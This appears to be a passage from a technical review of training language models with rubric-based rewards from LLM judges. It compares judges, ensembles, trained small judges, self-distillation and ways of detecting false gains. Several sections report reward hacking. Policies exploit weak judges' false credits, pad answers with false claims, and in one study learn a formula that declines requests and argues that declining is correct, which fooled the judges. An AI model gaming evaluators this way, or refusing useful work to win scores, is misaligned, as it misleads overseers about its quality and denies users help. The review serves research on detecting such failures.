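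Yu and colleagues blame imprecise or poorly grounded criteria, but the experiment can't separate bad criteria from bad verdicts because the same model produced both. Two more runs would help, one with Gemini writing the criteria and GPT-audio-1.5 judging, and one with the roles reversed. Without them, a developer who can afford a strong model for only one role doesn't know which role to give it.

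The judge's accuracy did not limit the policy's accuracy either. With Gemini as judge, the policy reached 85.9% on MMAU's questions about sounds, almost ten points above Gemini itself. This is possible because the answer key, not Gemini, determines which answers are correct, although there is no such key for the reasoning.

### How many new credits are false

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI changed the judge while keeping the rubrics fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, using each set once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini was clearly the weaker judge in their earlier test against the reference panel. All other settings were the same in the four runs.

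A policy's reward can rise because its answers improve or because the judge gives more false credits. To estimate the second effect, the researchers took 300 test prompts per field and graded the policy's answers every 25 steps, with both the training judge and the panel. They then looked only at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. For criterion k of prompt i, let N be 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and let U be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With w as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

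$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, U_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits five criteria with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the whole panel rejects two of them, with weights of 5 and 3. The exploitation rate is then 8/20, or 40%. A criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
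|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 15% and 21% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight in medicine and three quarters in science went to criteria that no panel member accepted. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share was much lower and did not trend upward, but it stayed well above zero.

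New credits also seem less reliable than a judge's credits in general. By the earlier estimate, about 44% of GPT-4o-mini's credits on the untrained policy's science answers were false, compared with 63% of its new credits at the first measurement. This makes sense because a criterion that has just changed from "not met" to "met" is often a borderline case.

The rate may rise because the policy is producing more answers that fool the judge, or because it is running out of real improvements, so that false credits form a larger share of new credits. The panel's rewards suggest that the second cause played a part. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.246 to 0.358 in the first 150 steps, reached 0.379 by step 250 and was down to 0.360 at step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250 and then stayed roughly level. Meanwhile, GPT-4o-mini's rewards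 kept increasing. Training with the weak judge therefore did improve the policy, but most of the real gain came early.

As a check from outside the training setup, GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 was neither a training judge nor a panel member.

| Training step | Score with GPT-4o-mini as judge | Score with GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
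| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policies trained with the weak and strong judges were equally good after 50 steps and still only 0.010 apart at step 200. After that, the weak judge's policy got worse, while the strong judge's policy kept improving until about step 350, when it reached 0.319. At its peak, the weak judge's policy had gained about three quarters as much as the strong judge's policy had at its own peak. By step 450, the weak judge's policy had lost about a fifth of that gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores give 19%.) In this experiment, a better judge kept training useful for longer but hardly changed how fast the policy improved at first.

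When frontier models compared answers without a rubric, they rated all four trained policies below the untrained one, even those trained with the strong judge. In medicine, the overall quality rating fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to small policies. The panel gave the larger policies higher rewards, but GPT-4o-mini's rewards ended at similar levels for all three sizes. A developer who watched only the training reward would have concluded that the extra parameters had not helped. Mahmoud and colleagues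 did not train the larger policies with GPT-OSS-120B, so it is unclear whether a more capable policy needs a more capable judge.

This is the cleanest of the four comparisons, but it still uses only two judges and one run per setting. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is not, so the flat exploitation rate could come from better knowledge, more reasoning before each verdict, or both.

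### Five judges with the same rubrics

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science rubrics. They used five judges in turn: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned a single rating.

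On the English part of HealthBench, the five policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The untrained policy scored 0.257, so training with the best judge raised the score about twice as much as training with the worst. Qwen3-4B, a finished model of the same size from the same developers, scored 0.307, so the trained policies ended above or below it depending on the judge.

On GPQA-Diamond, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. Each score is the share of answers that match an answer key, averaged over five training runs, so neither an evaluator's preferences nor one lucky run can explain the spread. But the test used only half of the benchmark, or 99 questions, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only about six questions.

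The ranking of the judges was much less stable than the spread. The researchers ran some comparisons on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens instead of 8,192.

| Judge during training | All English prompts, long answers allowed | 1,000 prompts, answers cut short |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | 0.266 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.310 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.317 |
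| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 0.296 and 0.339 | 0.208 |

The policy trained with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as judge scored lowest of the five when long answers were allowed. When answers were cut short, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge whose credits were most reliable at Scale AI, scored lowest by a wide margin and did worse than the untrained policy. This is at least partly because 97% of its answers hit the length limit and lost their endings. But that can't be the whole cause, since 76% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3.1's policy also hit the limit and it still scored highest of the trained policies in the table.

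The score of 0.208 is fair if the product has a length limit, because the truncated test then measures a real failure that the training judge did not prevent. But if users will read long answers to the end, the test lowers the policy's score for harmless length. The ranking also varied by subject, and no judge's policy was best on all seven HealthBench themes.

GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge at Scale AI, yet here the policy trained with it apparently scored above 0.330 on the full test, near the top of the range. Combining ratings from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.330, which the researchers describe as slightly worse than using either judge alone. However, GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluator for HealthBench, which may have inflated its policy's score, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Regrading the saved answers with another company's model would show how much of the score remains,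 and would require no new training.

The two studies differ in other ways that could change how the judges rank, so a ranking from one setup may not hold in another. At Scale AI, GPT-OSS-120B gave a separate verdict on each criterion, while at Berkeley it gave one score for the whole rubric. The Berkeley team also ran its judges with little or no reasoning, which may put a reasoning model at a disadvantage. The policies differed too, as Scale AI started from a model that could already follow instructions.

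### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge better for training. The study followed the gold-standard design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. These smaller models judged rollouts while the policies were being trained, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished policies. In the main experiments, the judges scored general quality without prompt-specific rubrics.

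Some of the judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The others, with up to 8 billion, learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to GPT-OSS-120B's.

Before this training, Qwen3 models generally agreed more with GPT-OSS-120B when they reasoned, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. Based on this test alone, a developer would probably have chosen the judges that don't reason, since they cost less to run.

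Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps, using judges that reasoned and judges that did not. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's began to fall. This happened even with a 14-billion-parameter judge. In contrast, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters received very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B on both training and test prompts.

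When the researchers read the answers, they found that the successful policies had learned a formula that declined the user's request and argued that declining was correct. The policies had not become more helpful, but the judges still scored these answers highly. The formula also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy beat the baseline answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, both far more capable models.

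Early trials had already produced answers designed to win high scores, so the researchers had added a rule and some formatting safeguards to the scoring prompt. The policies evidently still learned a formula for getting high scores.

Policies hacked the reward whether or not the judge reasoned. When the judge did not reason, the hacking showed up as falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B, the gold-standard judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges exploited a weakness that GPT-OSS-120B shared, so it gave them high scores, and the failure became clear only when a person read their outputs.

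The reasoning judges' training may explain this. They learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well as its scores, while the other judges had only the scores. Reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the imitation stage, were much less useful. So the experiment varies how closely a judge copies the gold standard as well as whether it reasons. A close copy probably shares the gold standard's blind spots, so a policy trained against the copy will learn to exploit the original too.

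Two further results have the same limitation, because they rely on scores from GPT-OSS-120B, which the policies were able to fool. Policies scored higher when their judges reasoned for longer, and judges that scored directly still did not produce good policies when given rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B.

This makes Scale AI's low exploitation rates less reassuring, because its strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A rubric with specific requirements may well block this particular formula, since a refusal to answer the bicarbonate question would not contain "150 mEq". But Scale AI's runs ended after fewer than 500 steps, while the Meta and Yale team trained for up to 1,200, so a judge that held up in Scale AI's runs may still fail in longer ones.

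### Whether the gain scales with the judge

Yu and colleagues found that using Gemini 3.1 Pro as both rubric generator and judge worked better than using GPT-audio-1.5 for both. They write that their gains scale with the capability of the generator and judge, but their evidence is this one comparison. Showing scaling in the usual sense would require several judges of increasing ability and a curve that predicts the result for the next one. None of the four studies provides such a curve.

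"Ability" means something different in each study, which is part of the difficulty. GPT-audio-1.5 is considered a weak judge compared with Gemini, although it answered MMAR's questions better than any of the policies did. Scale AI measured ability by agreement with a panel, and the judge that agreed with the panel more often produced the better policy. In the Meta and Yale study, however, judges with similar agreement produced policies with very different scores. Size is no better a measure, since a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters led to higher gold-standard scores than a direct judge with 14 billion.

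The evidence indicates that frequent undeserved credit from the judge limits how long the policy can train before it gets worse. In the one experiment that measured this directly, switching to a more reliable judge raised the policy's peak performance by about a third of the gain achieved with the original judge. The ranking of reasonably competent judges depends on the test, the answer limit, the evaluator and the form of the verdict.

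A better experiment would use judges from one family, so that they differ mainly in ability. GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 would suit, because their agreement with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rises in that order. The rubrics would stay fixed, and each judge would train several policies from different random seeds. A model from another family would grade the policies' answers, and people would read a sample of them.

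The runs would also have to be long enough. At Scale AI, a 50-step run would have shown no difference between the two judges, and a 200-step run would have ended just as the weak judge's policy peaked. Developers who choose a judge through short training runs should therefore continue at least one run per judge until the score from an independent grader stops rising, even if the training reward still looks good.

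## Training with a weaker or cheaper judge

The most reliable judges are often expensive, and a training run can call the judge a million times. Whether a cheaper judge is good enough depends partly on whether a policy can become better than the judge used to train it.

### Whether the judge is a ceiling

A model that learns by copying another model's answers will struggle to surpass it, whereas a judge only scores answers that the policy wrote. The judge may be unable to solve the problem itself. But in Rad and colleagues' model, if the judge is more likely to credit a correct answer than a wrong one and its mistakes are random, those mistakes only slow the policy's learning.

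Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one. Solving an equation may take a page of algebra, while checking the solution takes one substitution. The judge may also have information that the policy lacks, such as the dose given in the criterion in the bicarbonate example. Gunjal and colleagues encourage this by telling the rubric generator, which sees the reference answer, to turn any required conclusion into an essential criterion.

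There is no good reason to expect a policy's ability to be strictly capped at the judge's level, although there is little experimental evidence against such a cap. In the audio experiments, a policy beat its judge by almost ten points on questions about sounds, but much of its reward came from an answer key. A cleaner test would be to train a policy on the judge's verdicts alone, have the policy and the judge answer the same test questions, and ask experts to grade both sets of answers.

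The case for a practical cap is stronger, because a judge's error rates change as the policy changes. If the policy finds a type of wrong answer that the judge credits more often than correct ones, training favours that type, even if the policy could have answered correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) studies one such weakness, which it calls vacuous credit, by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

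In Scale AI's runs, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked earlier and then got worse, which fits this account. A remedy for a weak judge therefore has to make its mistakes harder to exploit, give it knowledge it lacks, or remove it from training.

### Combining two judges

Liu and colleagues at Berkeley, who compared the five single judges above, also trained policies with pairs of judges. Their method gives more weight to the more confident judge and ignores rollouts on which the two strongly disagree.

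One rollout from their training logs shows why both parts matter. The model was asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential criterion required the answer to say they should not, but the model argued that overriding her refusal can be justified. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96.

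These ratings are fractions because the method reads the probability p(k) that a judge assigns to each rating k, not just the rating it prints. The expected rating E and the confidence c are

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k), \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E)^2\,p(k)}$$

Suppose GPT-4o-mini gave the rating 5 a probability of 99% and the rating 4 a probability of 1%. Its confidence is then 0.99. If DeepSeek split its probability 20%, 64% and 16% over the ratings 1, 2 and 3, its confidence is 0.74. The reward is the confidence-weighted average, divided by 5:

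$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{0.99 \times 4.99 + 0.74 \times 1.96}{0.99 + 0.74} \approx 0.74$$

The weighting makes the reward less accurate here than a plain average, which would give 0.70, because the more certain judge missed the violation.

The next step corrects this. The ratings differ by 3.03, which is 76% of the largest possible gap of 4. That exceeds Liu and colleagues' 30% threshold for medicine, so the method replaces the reward with the average reward of the group's remaining rollouts. The advantage becomes zero, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages the bad answer, even though DeepSeek had judged it correctly.

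| Pair of judges | Better judge alone | Ratings combined | Combined, disagreements dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.364 |

These are HealthBench scores. Combining the ratings did not beat the better judge in either pair unless the method also dropped ratings on which the judges disagreed. The plain averaging result comes from the pair that included the weakest of the five judges, so averaging two good judges might do better.

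GPT-4o-mini again graded the answers, which could favour the second pair, so Liu and colleagues regraded the saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone fell by 3.1 points, while that of the policy trained with the best ensemble fell by 0.9 and still ranked first. On GPQA-Diamond, the ensemble-trained policy scored 0.412 and the policy trained with the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that Liu and colleagues say is not statistically significant.

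The threshold results suggest some caution about the medical gain too. With the Gemini pair, on 1,000 prompts, dropping no rollouts gave a score of 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273 and dropping 5% gave 0.330. It's hard to see how dropping 2% of rollouts could lower the score by four points, so variation between training runs may explain much of the difference. That variation could be as large as the ensemble's 2.5-point lead. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

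The ensemble's judge calls cost $4.46 over 100 training steps with 6,400 rollouts, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone, whose policy scored 0.335. But dropping disagreements can't catch a mistake that both judges make. In the Meta and Yale experiments, the formula for declining requests scored highly with both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so an ensemble of the two might well have kept it.

### Training a small judge

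Developers can also improve a small judge by training it, if they have pairs of answers labeled to show which one people preferred. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Rubric-ARM, a system of two Qwen3-8B models. One writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two answers.

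Both models first imitate synthetic examples. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them:

1. The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt. The judge gets a reward of 1 if it picks the preferred answer, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.
2. The judge stays fixed, and the generator gets a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.

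If the generator and the judge were updated at the same time, the generator would be learning to write for a judge that keeps changing. The order also matters, since updating the generator before the judge lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues argue that updating the judge first helps because a better judge gives the generator a less noisy reward.

The accuracy of 74.8% was higher than the 70.1% for a similar pair of models trained only to imitate examples, and the 58.9% for Qwen3-8B without training. A pair of inexpensive commercial models, with GPT-4.1-mini as generator and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as judge, reached 71.3%. The stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 78.5%.

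The policy writes a reference answer for the judge to compare rollouts with, always choosing its most probable next token. The judge compares each rollout with this answer twice, once in each order, and the reward is the share of comparisons the rollout wins. GRPO with these rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on several tests from 46.8 to 55.4. One of the tests was IFEval, where rules check whether answers follow instructions exactly, and strict accuracy there rose from 72.5% to 76.2%. Rewards from RM-R1, another trained judge, raised the average to 52.3.

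Rubric-ARM's training has the same weakness as other outcome rewards, because the judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) show in *C2* that a small model's own rubrics can mislead it. On 300 difficult pairs, a trained Qwen3-8B judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric. Good rubrics raised its accuracy to 74.7%, and bad ones lowered it to 49.3%. C2 therefore trains the judge to reject bad rubrics and the generator to write good ones.

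The method needs no one to label the rubrics. For each of 5,000 preference pairs, the base model writes 16 rubrics and then judges the pair with each of them. The effect of a rubric r shows in the margin

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{preferred answer} \mid r) - \log p(\text{other answer} \mid r)$$

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% increases the margin to 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers the probability to 30% reduces the margin to −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers the probability to 55% counts as neither, because the model still picks the preferred answer.

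C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair and trains the generator to prefer the helpful one. It rewards the judge for choosing the right answer and for labelling the rubric correctly. When the trained judge labels a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

Qwen3-8B averaged 74.7% on four benchmarks without rubrics, 78.5% with C2, and 78.4% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. C2 did not match the larger model's rubrics when the base model was Tulu3-8B, which scored 58.3% with C2 and 70.4% with those rubrics. A developer with a weak judge would therefore do much better to use rubrics from a stronger model. C2 also uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgment as a judge without rubrics.

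Policies trained on C2's choices beat those trained with the rubric-free judge by 6.0 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval with Tulu3 and by 2.7 points with Qwen3. But the judge ranked answers that the policy had sampled before training, so the policy could not gradually discover the judge's mistakes by trying new answers. These gains are therefore little evidence of how well C2 would work in a long GRPO run.

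### Showing the judge evidence

A weak judge may lack the facts it needs, but developers can supply them. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged the policy's rollouts using the passage and the rubric.

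On held-out questions, the policy's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while supervised training on answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. The policy came close to GPT-OSS-120B's score, although its judge was the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The same judge also scored the test. If another judge had confirmed the result, it would be good evidence that the judge's ability does not strictly cap what the policy can learn.

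Four benchmarks with answer keys give a more independent check:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The science gains are the largest, as expected from training on scientific documents. However, the untrained model did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so some of the gain may come from handling the format better.

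Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they report only one training run, did not have humans check the judge, and cannot rule out that the policy learned to exploit it. They also did not isolate the effect of any component. They did not train a policy with the same judge but without the passage, so they did not measure how much the hidden evidence helped. The closest test is Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, where giving the judge a reference answer raised the policy's score by about eight points.

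Evidence can also mislead a judge. In about a third of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the judge treated content as stated when the response had left it out. A judge that has just read the right answer in a passage may be especially likely to make this mistake.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) guard against judge errors on questions about images. Their judge never sees the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit a rollout that doesn't state it. For criteria that a program can check, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the rollout without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. The judge grades only the other criteria, using a written reference. The same model does the extraction and the judging. Before policy training, they trained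 it on the median verdicts of several frontier models, and it reached 95.0% accuracy per criterion. Across three training sets and 15 benchmarks, the resulting policies averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than policies trained with outcome rewards alone. This approach needs strong models only to prepare the rubrics and the judge's training data.

### Training without a judge

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) use a rubric but no judge. They noticed that a model's answers improve when its prompt includes the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 33% of the weighted medical criteria without the rubric and 78% with it. Their method trains the model to give answers closer to the ones it gives with the rubric, but without seeing it.

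It uses two copies of the model. The student sees only the prompt q and writes a rollout y. The teacher, whose parameters never change, sees the prompt, the rubric R and the part of the rollout written so far. At each of the T tokens, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token, π_S, closer to the teacher's, π_T:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

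D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. In the bicarbonate example, a student that has just written "over the first four hours, give" might favour "780". The teacher is given the criterion about 150 mEq and would favour "150", so the update shifts the student towards that dose at that token. A GRPO reward would instead apply to the whole rollout.

Rezaei and colleagues trained four Qwen models in each field with this self-distillation method and with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge. GPT-5.4 graded the results. On average, the models gained 6.1 points from self-distillation and 5.9 from GRPO in medicine, and 4.9 and 4.5 in science. Most results come from a single run, and the researchers treat differences below one point as parity. Results for individual models varied more. On HealthBench, for example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 3.4 points from GRPO and nothing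 from self-distillation.

They also replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B for one policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows its best scores on held-out prompts.

| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 32.4% |
| GRPO, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 35.5% | 36.3% |
| GRPO, GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| Self-distillation, no judge | 36.8% | 35.9% |

The stronger judge made little difference in medicine but raised the gain in science from 3.9 to 6.8 points. This supports the idea that the judge's ability limits what a model learns in practice, and suggests that the limit can be much lower in one field than in another.

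Self-distillation uses no judge that the policy could exploit, which may be why it led to fewer false claims than GRPO with GPT-4o-mini. A language model extracted and checked the medical claims in HealthBench answers. The untrained model made 15.8 claims per answer, of which 30.5% (about 5) were false. After GRPO it made 38.4, with 45.1% (about 17) false, and after self-distillation 25.8, with 35.1% (about 9) false. Both methods also added correct claims, so the extra length was not all padding.

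The method has its own limit, because the student can learn only what the teacher does when shown the rubric. Students stayed far below that limit, recovering about 20% of the teacher's advantage in medicine and 11% in science. The method also does little for reasoning traces. With reasoning models, the teacher's trace may mention the rubric, which the student never sees, so Rezaei and colleagues train only on the tokens of the final answer. This raised scores by 2 to 4 points, but it can change the trace only indirectly.

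### Cost and remaining risk

GRPO in these experiments needed 80 judge calls per prompt, or about 1.0 million for the medical data and 1.6 million for science. At the rates in Liu and colleagues' runs, a million calls would cost about $155 with GPT-4o-mini and $2,900 with GPT-4o. The real figures would be higher, because Liu and colleagues' judge at Berkeley returned a single digit, while Scale AI's returned a verdict on every criterion. Small runs cost little, and *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 for 50 training steps. Slow or failed judge calls can be a bigger problem than cost, because they delay the whole update.

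Developers can also reduce the judge's work per rollout. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model of test questions to select the criteria that best separate the current rollouts, and send only those to the judge. They report fewer judge requests and results competitive with GRPO. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a judge that uses a linear classifier on top of a frozen model to estimate the probability that a rollout meets each criterion, instead of writing a verdict.

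| Approach | Cost | Need for a strong model | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cheap judges, disagreements dropped | Two judge calls per rollout | None for judging | Both judges accept the same bad answer |
| Rubric-ARM or C2 | Training two small models on preference labels, then running both | Low, but C2 did poorly with a weak base model | The judge is right for bad reasons, or the policy learns its mistakes |
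| Judge with a hidden source passage | One call per rollout, with a long prompt | For writing questions and rubrics, once | The judge credits facts that are only in the passage |
| Self-distillation | One rollout per prompt and no judge calls | For writing rubrics, if no people do it | The policy cannot use the rubric well, and its reasoning trace gets no direct training |

A developer can cheaply test whether self-distillation is worth trying by adding the rubrics to the policy's prompt and measuring how much its answers improve. If they hardly improve, the policy has little to gain from self-distillation, and the money is better spent on a judge. Improving the reasoning trace still requires a judge that reads it, and a pair of judges from different companies is the easiest upgrade to test.

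## Detecting gains that are not real improvement

A policy's reward can rise without its answers improving, either because the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet or because the rubric omits something that matters. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question gives the right dose for the right reasons, then adds a dangerous claim about potassium. No criterion mentions potassium, so even a perfect judge would give this answer full marks.

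Regrading the same answers on the same rubric with stronger judges therefore reveals only criteria that the original judge misread. To find what the rubric omits, someone has to assess the answers without it.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with GPT-OSS-120B, their strong judge, and had a reference panel of three models compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The answers and the judges were the same both times, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

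Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This comparison somewhat favoured the untrained model's shorter answers, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medicine. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. It corresponds to roughly one more false claim per answer on the judges' scale.

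Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded adding content much more than avoiding mistakes. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for criteria that require safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

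The evidence linking these criteria to the lower quality is only correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on a different mix of criteria. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20). But they also tended to contain more claims overall (0.44), and the proportion of false claims was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01).

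The same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in quality, because the policy did not train on them and the judges did not see them when rating the answers. The prompts may have led to less padding.

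### When easy criteria make up for a missed essential one

A rubric can also include the essential requirement but give it too little weight, which is how an answer with a dangerous bicarbonate dose could score 0.81. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in additive rubrics, which explicitly sum the scores for each criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether a response makes the right decision for the user. For example, an emergency referral should be clear and not buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and the training reward used neither set of criteria.

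Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case.

The incentive was already present before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This test needs only some judge calls, so developers can run it on their own rubrics.

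### Protocol-level rubrics

The proposed remedy groups a prompt's criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as recognising an emergency or planning tests. A dimension earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each one also ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole dimension whatever else the answer contains. If q_i is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, and I_k is the set of criteria in dimension k, the reward is

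$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. The grouped version has four dimensions: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), examinations and tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency dimension fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. Suppose this recommendation is a criterion with a weight of 10, and an answer omits it but meets every other criterion. The additive reward is 223/233, or 0.96, while the grouped reward is 174/233, or 0.75.

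The table compares this method with several alternatives. All scores are out of 100.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive rubric | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, important criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Additive, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Additive, moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |
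| Additive, with one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
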